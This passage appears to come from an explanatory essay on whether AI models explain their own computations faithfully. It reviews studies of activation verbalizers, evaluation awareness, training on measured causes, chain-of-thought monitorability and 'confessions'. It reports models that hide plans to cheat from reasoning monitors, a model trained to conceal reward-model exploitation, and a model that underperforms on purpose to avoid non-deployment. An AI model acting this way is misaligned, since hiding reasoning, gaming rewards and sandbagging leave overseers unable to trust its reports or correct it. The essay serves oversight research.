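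The descriptions contain many errors that have no obvious use as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer makes false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat through training. Claims about the general theme are more accurate than claims about names or details. For example, the verbalizer might describe a text about Korean historical records by naming a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* quotes the figures for Claude Opus 4.6: 64% of claims about themes were true, 28% about named entities, and 24% about details.

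In principle, the reconstructor could help tell true claims from false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the trend was too noisy to check any single claim reliably. Repetition was a better sign that a claim was true, since true claims were more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring positions.

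Šekrst and Geld draw a less favourable conclusion from the same experiment. Removing a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the text rather than whether it is true. They also argue that if the loss penalized falsehood, false claims should become rarer with training, and they don't.

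*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how much the result depends on the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained one autoencoder in the normal way. For another, they told Claude to write summaries in which every statement was false. The table shows the FVE and an AI judge's rating of how many claims about the text were true.

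| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructs the activations almost as well as the first, even though almost nothing it writes is true. This is partly because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up the rest. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which is about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The reconstructor might also have learned to read a pattern in the invented details.

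In the same study, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, and training removed nearly all of it within 200 rounds. Training seems able to discard material that carries no information. But training didn't replace false statements with true ones, and in the normal run the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds. The experiment used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's setup for that model, so the decline may not occur in larger autoencoders. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate about the text than this one, despite a lower FVE of 0.61.

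Two other tests suggest that reconstruction depends more on a description's general meaning than on its specifics. In one, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims made by a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. He thinks most of the details that had no noticeable effect were never in the activations, in which case the verbalizer must have added them.

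Denamganaï compared pairs of descriptions by passing both through the reconstructor and checking which reconstruction was closer to the real activations. A conversation's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hardly distinguishable from guessing. But he had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true. Since many of its specific claims are false, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%.

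### What the verbalizer picks up

Some of the descriptions' content does come from the activations and affect the main model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activations at the line break referred to a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words such as "carrots". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the main model's activations. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

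An edit that mentions a mouse might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting difference to the activations made odd numbers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the verbalizer captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations influence the choice but point out that an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs would respond to the same edit. The behaviour was also brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

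The most practical result concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might behave well in a safety test because it recognizes the test, without ever mentioning this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the verbalizer's description of at least one position referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. In the coding test, the model never mentioned its suspicion.

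Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it:

- They compared tests with real use. Of 16 tests, 10 had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and in both the user was designing evaluations.
- They steered the main model, using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a similar prompt that doesn't. Adding this difference raised the measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
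- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences could be noise.

This is good evidence that the measure tracks something connected with being tested. Šekrst and Geld argue that it might be tracking the artificial tone of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, which the same manipulations would also change. The steering experiment narrows the possibilities, because its prompts were chosen to differ in whether they announce a test. But it shows that the verbalizer can detect a signal researchers have added, and we still don't know what the verbalizer describes when they haven't added one. The percentages also aren't probabilities. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the measure showed less awareness than the model expressed in words, apparently because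 50 positions covered so little of a long response.

Anthropic also had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models and to hide this. With an autoencoder and no access to the training data, the agent found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of the information in its descriptions may have come from its own weights instead of the activations. This makes it harder to tell whether a description reports what happened in a particular computation, though it hardly matters to an auditor who only needs a lead.

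### From contents to reasons

A description of activations does not by itself explain an output, since the bank's verbalizer could mention both the debt ratio and the postcode without indicating which one led to the refusal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method shows what the activations encode at one point, but not how the main model combines information across layers. It also can't show which part of the activations led to which part of a description, and the verbalizer is capable enough to add inferences of its own. The method becomes impractical for texts of more than about ten thousand tokens, because each position takes hundreds of tokens to describe.

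Bazzani and Mossing tested several uses closer to what an overseer needs. In one, they gave Qwen3-8B a text and asked about its author's native language, the author's age or the period in which it was written. The model almost always did better when it read the verbalizer's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions contained information that the model couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either, so for these questions a capable enough outside model would be more useful than the autoencoder.

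They also tried to reduce false claims directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, an AI judge compared each description with the text and with several likely continuations, and rewarded accurate claims. This improved accuracy substantially. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. The judge was instructed not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them.

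Dingeto's remedy is to train the main model instead, so that small predictors attached to its activations can recover facts chosen in advance. This forces the model to keep those facts where a simple probe can find them. In his template stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the verbalizers were correct a little under half the time, compared with almost never in the control. The method needs correct answers for whatever facts the developers choose, so the bank could use it for the reasons behind its refusals only if it had already measured those reasons.

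One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests does concern the reason for an output. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then a final question with the square on a wrong option. When the model got that question wrong, they removed the square and asked again, to see whether it had caused the mistake. An AI judge then tried to determine whether the square was the cause from the verbalizer's description of the activations there. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, although reconstruction kept improving. An improved autoencoder that raised most of the other scores didn't raise this one.

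Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with edited prompts. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. One possibility they suggest is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, in which case a better verbalizer wouldn't help.

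## Can explanations be trained on measured causes instead of the overseer's opinion?

The bank vetted its training data by rerunning its network and threw out the 80 refusals whose measured reason differed from the officer's. It could instead keep them and train on the measured reasons. The faithful explainer would then get all 1,000 cases right, and the human simulator would get 920 right.

In the earlier formula for the loss, the error rates become $e_F = 0$ and $e_S = 0.08$, so the faithful explainer has the lower loss when

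$$\lambda\,(R_F - R_S) < 0.08.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, training selects the faithful explainer unless its penalty is at least 0.8 higher than the simulator's. When the labels were the officer's grades, training selected it only if its penalty was more than 0.8 lower. The right-hand side is the share of training cases in which the measurement disagrees with the officer's guess, so a bank that can run only a few experiments should run them on cases where it suspects the officer is wrong.

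### Training on the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers on measurements like these in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one experiment, they gave the main model multiple-choice exam questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became. In another, the main model completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers copied some activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into the run on Paris, a technique called activation patching, and recorded whether the answer changed from "France".

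They left the main model unchanged and trained a separate explainer to state the result. The explainer started as a copy of either the main model or a different one. The table shows how often the explainer got the result exactly right, including the new answer if there was one.

| Main model | Explainer | Copied activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
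| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

Training made a large difference. Before it, Qwen said that removing the hint would change the output on only 8.6% of questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the output about half the time.

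Labels based on measured causes cost more than an officer's opinion, but not prohibitively so. Karvonen and colleagues use an AI agent that edits prompts to find out what drives a model's behaviour. They put the cost of a full investigation, which runs 5 to 15 experiments, at about one to two dollars.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Li and colleagues tested for *privileged access*. They say a model has it if, after training, it explains its own internal computation better than other models with the same training can. In the table, each model explains itself better than the other model explains it, and the gap is largest when Qwen predicts the effect of removing a hint from its own prompt.

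A further test makes the result harder to interpret. When Qwen was trained to predict the effect of copied activations without seeing them, it still got 59.9% exactly right, compared with 64.0% when it could see them. It also still beat Llama, which did see them. So most of Qwen's accuracy doesn't come from reading the activations. This may be because the explainer has nearly the same weights as the main model and therefore tends to give the same answers, though the experiment didn't test this. In the hint experiment, the explainer could ignore the hint, answer the exam question itself and report that answer. This would be closer to rerunning the network than to looking inside it. The explainer still wouldn't be a human simulator, because its answers would depend on what this model does and not on what a person expects.

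The team also trained explainers to describe *features*, directions in the activations that tend to become active on a recognizable kind of text. Here, an AI judge compared each description with a reference description. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9. Its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to make the smaller model's activations more like those of the 70B model.

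*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own kind of activations, while any other model has to learn to convert them. On this view, the result doesn't show that a model has a special way of observing itself. This objection fits the conversion results well but explains less about the hint experiment, where both explainers read ordinary text.

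The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that evidence from elsewhere is mixed. It cites an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations seemed to use information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. But in another study, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, no better than another model's. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) found a clearer advantage when it rewarded a model for answering questions about itself in ways that matched its actual behaviour. Outside models trained on the same data did substantially worse.

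These comparisons are stricter than the earlier ones with outsiders' guesses, because here the outsider also trains on the measurements. But an explanation can be faithful even if the explainer has no privileged access. If an unrelated model learns to name the postcode whenever the postcode decided a loan, the applicant gets the right reason. Privileged access matters more for choosing which model to train and for how many experiments the training needs. In the feature task, with less than 1% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on its own features, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower.

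### Naming the word that mattered

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a simpler measurement. They had Tulu-2, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 2, classify short texts. For each text $x$ and each word $w$ in it, they replaced the word with a "[REDACTED]" marker and measured how much less probable the model's original prediction $\hat y$ became:

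$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}).$$

The researchers used the word with the highest influence as the label and built three styles of explanation from it. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the word might be "hate". In the *attribution* style, the model names the word. In the *redaction* style, it rewrites the text with the word blacked out. In the *counterfactual* style, it changes the text so that its own prediction should flip, for example to "I love waking up early".

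They trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 50,000 explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the models wouldn't forget how to do other things. To test an explanation, they edited the text based on it and checked whether the prediction changed. The table shows how often the larger model's prediction changed, before and after training on the same style and task.

| Task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
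|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative post | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| Topic of a news headline | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Seven of the nine scores rose. Training the models on the correct classifications instead of explanations mostly left the scores flat or lowered them, so extra practice at the tasks doesn't account for the gains. The scores look low partly because many texts contain no single word whose removal flips the prediction. On posts, even the attribution labels passed the test only 30.4% of the time.

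Some of the training transferred between styles. A model trained only to name influential words also got better at blacking them out and at writing counterfactuals, even though a counterfactual contradicts the prediction and may need words that aren't in the original text. Transfer to new tasks was weaker and only reliable for attribution. Training on posts raised the attribution score by 7.2 percentage points for pairs of sentences and 4.4 points for headlines. Attribution was also the only style in which models trained to give one word did consistently better when they gave several, in comparisons between explanations with the same number of words.

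Doi and colleagues worried that the models had learned a trick suited to the test. The same model named words such as "hate" and "can't" for posts but "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines, which suggests that it wasn't following one fixed rule, such as choosing from a set list of words. But it could still have learned to pick whichever word looks most relevant to the task, and a reader would probably pick "hate" too. The study doesn't compare the explanations with people's guesses, so it can't show how often the measured cause differed from the word a reader would pick. Those cases are the ones that would distinguish a faithful explainer from a human simulator.

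The scores are also harder to interpret because the explainer and the classifier are the same network, and training changed how it classified. After the larger model learned to name words, its accuracy on headlines fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. Some of its explanations may have passed the test because its predictions had become easier to flip.

### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

If an explanation doesn't match a model's behaviour, training can remove the mismatch by changing either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, make this choice explicit. They ask a model how it handles a certain kind of request and, separately, give it a request of that kind. A consistency score measures how well the explanation fits the response, and reinforcement learning raises that score. Unlike the consistency checks in the ELK report, which mostly compare an explainer's answers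 with each other, this one compares them with what the model does. The loss is

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{explanation}},$$

where $\lambda$ is no longer the weight of a penalty but the share of training that goes into changing behaviour. At $\lambda = 0$, training rewards only changes to the explanation, and at $\lambda = 1$, only changes to the behaviour.

Their cleanest experiment used imaginary coins. The model first learned to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of them, nobody ever told it the probability. The researchers then had it state a probability $p$ for 40 of those coins and scored $p$ against $h$ heads and $t$ tails that the model itself had produced:

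$$\frac{h \log p + t \log(1 - p)}{h + t}.$$

If the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails, the best possible answer is $p = 0.7$. No judge's opinion enters the score, so an answer gains nothing by merely sounding right. For 10 coins left out of this step, the $R^2$ between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

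Their other experiment asked Llama-3.1-8B to state rules for when it refuses requests, such as those involving privacy or hate speech. A rule in English doesn't assign a probability to a response, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the same Llama model, with different ethical outlooks, to score how well the rules matched the responses. To test the rules, another company's model read each one and either predicted Llama's responses to new borderline requests or wrote new requests that the rule seemed to forbid. The table shows NSG, the share of the predictor's errors that the rules eliminated, and how often Llama refused the requests its rules seemed to forbid.

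| What training changed | NSG | Refused as the rule implied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9% | 36% |
| Explanations | 81% | 92% |
| Both | 66% | 91% |
| Behaviour | −29% | 62% |

Changing the behaviour made the model safer, cutting the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. The negative NSG partly reflects how the measure works. The trained model behaved more like a typical cautious assistant, so the predictor did better without any rule, which left less for the rule to add. Pres and colleagues also think the model may have followed its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

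If the bank trains the explanations to match the network's behaviour, the explainer learns to answer "postcode" in the 80 cases where the officer would have guessed "debt ratio". If it trains the behaviour to match the explanations instead, the explainer can keep answering "debt ratio" while the network learns to refuse people because of their debts. A human simulator would then become accurate without learning anything about the network. That might suit a bank that wants to stop using postcodes, but it wouldn't tell last year's applicants why they were turned down. The explanations might also be wrong in cases that training hadn't covered, because the explainer would still be predicting the officer.

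### Rules that match without explaining much

In one case, training only the explanations had the odd side effect of loosening the model's stated rule without changing its behavior. A user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might not fit a university's traditional values. Before training, the model offered to help even though its rule was against promoting discrimination, and all eight jurors found the response inconsistent with the rule. After training, the model still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. All eight jurors found this response consistent with the new rule.

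The jurors had instructions to reject any rule that wasn't relevant to the request, but they accepted this one, so the measurement failed along with the explanation. Someone who reads the new rule might still correctly expect the model to go along with most requests that aren't on the list, which may account for a good part of the high NSG. But the rule doesn't explain why the model helped with this request.

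Without safeguards, the models often settled on vague rules such as "be safe" for everything. Qwen3-8B had a different problem because it complied with nearly every training request. A vague rule and a precise one both matched its behavior, the same tie as on the bank's vetted data, so training did little to favor the precise one. Pres and colleagues conclude that the data must include both requests the model refuses and requests it complies with.

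### An explainer that learns the pattern of results

Training on measured labels penalizes an explainer for predicting the loan officer's opinion, but the explainer can still learn to match the labels without reading the network. An explainer that sees thousands of forms with the measured reason for each refusal may learn that "postcode" is usually the answer for certain districts when the debt ratio is below 35%. Its answers would match the measurements, including those that would surprise an officer. But if the bank then retrained the network to ignore postcodes, this explainer would still give postcode as the reason.

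In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a version of this failure with much simpler questions. They trained language models to report an internal number, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. The correct answer is always available, and the models learned to report it well on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with a different number while the model was running, the reports for neurons in late layers were no better than chance, except at the end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call *causal bypass*.

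Their remedy was to include such replacements in training. With $L_{\text{natural}}$ for errors on untouched activations and $L_{\text{replaced}}$ for errors on replaced ones, the loss is

$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1 - w)\,L_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,L_{\text{drift}},$$

where the last term penalizes changes in the model's ordinary output. This fixed most of the problem and slightly improved reports on untouched activations, especially for unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers that hadn't appeared in training.

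The bank could adapt this remedy by training the explainer on several versions of its network that weigh the entries on the form differently, with measured reasons for each version. Nobody has tried this on explanations of this kind. Because the same form would have different correct answers for different versions, an explainer could get them all right by reading the activations but not by looking only at the form.

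*Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some evidence that the failure isn't inevitable. It trained models to predict how changes in a prompt would affect their answers. The labels described each model's behaviour before training, but training changed that behaviour. The model's predictions ended up matching its new behaviour better than they matched the labels. A model that had only memorized a pattern in the labels wouldn't have followed that change.

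### Beyond the measured cases

The bank can measure the effect of each entry on a form, but there are no measured labels for reasons that can't be isolated, such as a language model's impression that a user is inexperienced. An explainer might report the network's computation when asked about debts and postcodes, but predict the overseer's answer when asked about anything else. Measured labels wouldn't penalize this, so training would again not favor reporting over predicting on those other questions. This is an inference from the argument about vetted data, not an experimental result, and how often it happens depends on how far training generalizes.

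Experiments with planted hints may overstate how well training on measured causes works. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points when the cause was a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general questions. Karvonen's group took their own training data from real user conversations, where the causes vary much more. They showed a model its earlier response and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change it. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. Training on these questions also improved the model's predictions on prompts from another source and on planted hints, which it had never seen in training.

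Training models to explain a behaviour in their own words is closer to what an overseer needs, but the results were weaker and more mixed. The labels may be part of the reason. The effect of an edit is measured, but the explanations in the training data came from the AI agent that chose the edits, so training on them again means training on an AI system's opinion, though a better informed one than a loan officer's.

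Even a measured label depends on the method of measurement. Suppose the loan network refuses an applicant with 9 points for debts and 4 for the postcode, because the total is over 10. If the bank tests each entry by setting its points to zero, either change leads to an approval. If it uses the average applicant's 3 points instead, changing the debt points still leads to an approval ($3 + 4 = 7$), but changing the postcode points doesn't ($9 + 3 = 12$). The label changes from "either" to "debt ratio" even though the network is the same. An explainer trained on these labels will learn the bank's method along with the facts about the network. This does little harm if readers of the explanations know the method, but a flaw in the method is more serious. For example, a bank that lowers the debt ratio by raising the salary will train the explainer to cite debts when the network was responding to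 salary. In Doi and colleagues' experiment, the labels likewise depend on how the model reacts to a "[REDACTED]" marker.

An explainer can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Li and colleagues took their reference descriptions of features from an automated system. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but the reference described it as technical terms about computing. The trained explainer correctly described it as phrases that draw a comparison or contrast, and received the lowest possible score. Among 100 answers with that score, a person attributed about 44 to poor references and about 27 to real mistakes by the explainer. Inconsistent errors like these may be harder to learn than a systematic flaw, such as the one with the salary.

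### Predicting the output but not how the model reached it

An explanation can pass every test of prediction and still misdescribe the computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, but said it had carried the 1. Carrying the 1 gives the right answer for any two numbers, so the explanation predicts the output wherever the model adds correctly. If researchers changed 36 to 37, both the explanation and the model would give 96. Training on labels obtained by changing the input would therefore never penalize the explanation.

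Changing the activations could show that the model's explanation is incomplete. If researchers disrupted the part that estimates the sum, the model would probably still get the last digit right but get the tens wrong. The explanation about carrying leaves out the estimate, so it wouldn't predict this error. But researchers have to suspect that the estimate exists before they can disrupt it and use the result as a label.

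The difference hardly matters for sums, but it could matter a great deal for loans. Suppose a network refuses an applicant because of their postcode, and the explainer says so, adding that loans in that district often go unpaid. In fact, the network uses the postcode to estimate the applicant's age and refuses people it classifies as old. The bank reruns the application with another postcode, and the network approves it. Both explanations predict that result, so training on it would reward the explainer for answering "postcode" without correcting its account of why the postcode mattered.

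## Does it help to stop rewarding explanations for being convincing?

The bank can measure only the causes it has thought to test. For other causes, it could stop training on its officers' grades, which favored the human simulator over the faithful explainer by 80 answers in every 1,000. This would remove the human simulator's advantage without giving the faithful explainer one. Any reason to expect true explanations would have to come from something else in the training.

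### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can spot its errors and unsafe behaviour from what it writes and does. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors do better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only the actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

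OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, includes early guidelines for reinforcement learning. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guideline describes intended practice, so it isn't evidence about how OpenAI trained any particular model.

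The reason for the rule is that a grade on the reasoning can change the text without changing what the model does. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a study from Google DeepMind, give the example of a model that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests and a penalty when a monitor catches it reasoning about how to cheat the tests. In earlier experiments of this kind, models tended to go on cheating and stop mentioning it. Kaufmann and colleagues predict the effect of a reward on the reasoning text from its relation to the reward for the final answer:

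| Relation to the answer reward | Example of a reward on the text | Can text that describes the computation earn it? | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when the model needs to cheat to pass the tests | No | Harder |
| Orthogonal | A reward for writing only in capital letters | Yes | None |
| Aligned | A reward for logically sound steps | Yes, and writing those steps improves the answer | Easier |

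Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, inserting a backdoor into code and tracking coins through a series of flips. Monitoring became much less effective under conflicting rewards and stayed effective under the others. The conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize in training. They attribute this difficulty to current models' strong tendency to write down the steps they use, which might explain why some earlier models didn't learn to hide their reasoning despite an incentive to do so.

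Leaving a text ungraded avoids conflicting rewards, but OpenAI's rule also excludes the aligned rewards that would make monitoring easier. A blanket rule still makes sense because developers can't always tell which kind of reward they have. If the bank used a language model that reasoned in writing, its officers might penalize any reasoning they found far-fetched, believing they were rewarding sound steps. Their penalty would conflict with the reward for the decision in the 80 cases where the postcode decided the refusal and the officers blamed the debt ratio, and the bank wouldn't know which cases those were.

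Training on the final answer still affects the reasoning, even if no grader reads it. Let $c$ be a reasoning text and $r$ the reward for the answer that follows. On average, reinforcement learning makes $c$ more likely when

$$A(c) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

is positive. Suppose the bank rewards its language model for matching past decisions. The model matches 90% of them when its reasoning discusses the postcode and 80% when it doesn't, and it discusses the postcode half the time. The average is 85%, so $A$ is $+0.05$ for texts that discuss the postcode and $-0.05$ for the others. Training makes discussion of the postcode more common because it helps the model to decide. But if the model can take the postcode into account without writing about it, it may match 90% of decisions either way. Then $A$ is zero for both kinds of text, and the answer reward gives the model no reason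 to mention the postcode.

There is some reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. A long proof is probably that hard, but a decision based on four entries on a form probably isn't. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their framework mainly to tasks this hard, and they don't assume the text always matches the internal computation.

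Models will probably need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks over time. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control the content of their reasoning text. Models that start out better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over the text. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Consistent with this, OpenAI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra showed a decline in monitorability, as Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

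A grader that can't read the reasoning can still penalize its length. In the coin task, a length penalty was one of the conflicting rewards, and the model learned abbreviations that made it ambiguous what it was reasoning about.

The rule also doesn't cover the explanation that the applicant receives, which is part of the final answer. Graders see that explanation, so the human simulator keeps its advantage there. The same weights produce both texts, so a habit of giving acceptable reasons in the answer might spread to the reasoning. If it doesn't, the bank can check the letter against the reasoning. If the reasoning was about the postcode and the letter is about debts, the mismatch would reveal the false explanation.

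### Paying separately for a confession

A separate grader could reward the final explanation regardless of how good the rest of the answer looks. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers introduced a similar training method called *confessions*. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reasoning behind the method and some later results.

After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, which is a report on its own answer. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, assesses whether its answer met each one, and then notes any uncertainties, conflicts or judgment calls. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty. The judge doesn't need to know the correct answers in advance, so OpenAI can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special tests of honesty.

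When confessions are rewarded separately from the task, a model that admits a fault keeps the reward it has already earned. Suppose it has cheated on a programming task and received 1 point. It gets another point if a judge accepts its report of what it did, and the judge accepts an honest confession every time and a false denial half the time. Confessing brings the total to 2 points, while denying brings it to 1.5 on average. With the same judge, denial would be the better choice if confessing cancelled the task point, because the honest model would then get 1 point and denial would still average 1.5.

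Barak and colleagues argue that a true confession is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie, even if a model can sometimes fool the judge. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the task's grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Confessing to the cheating can be easy even when the problem is hard, because the model can point to the lines of code that do it. Confessing honestly earns more reward than lying if the judge accepts true confessions more often than false ones. It is also easier for the judge to check a fault the model has pointed out than to search a whole answer for faults.

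An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as 12 and 18 in alternation, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of a different length, and during training the judge got worse at noticing that answers had broken the rule. The same judge also scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Even a judge that counts poorly can check a claim that a particular sentence is too long.

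Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. After training, when the model had behaved badly, its confessions more often included an admission that the bad behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less often expressed only uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, partly because false admissions of bad behaviour were already rare.

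It isn't clear how much of this is greater honesty. Barak and colleagues report that models are more likely to fail to confess when they are confused about what they did wrong than when they misbehaved on purpose. The training may therefore have taught the model to check its answers more carefully. That would help anyone using the confessions, but it wouldn't show that the model had stopped saying what a judge wants to hear.

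In one test, however, the model's confessions got worse after training, and this test is the most relevant to explanations. The model was told that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a motive to answer badly on purpose. In most of the failures, which the researchers regard as borderline, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

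The judge is also an overseer, so a model can learn to predict it. Whether training rewards true explanations depends on how often the judge accepts them compared with false ones. The table gives made-up figures for a model that has to explain a fault or a refused loan.

| Case | Judge accepts the true account | Judge accepts the best false account | Account that training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
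| A sentence has the wrong length | 95% | 50% | True |
| The postcode decided, and the applicant has hardly any debt | 90% | 30% | True |
| The postcode decided, and the debt ratio is a bit high | 10% | 90% | False |

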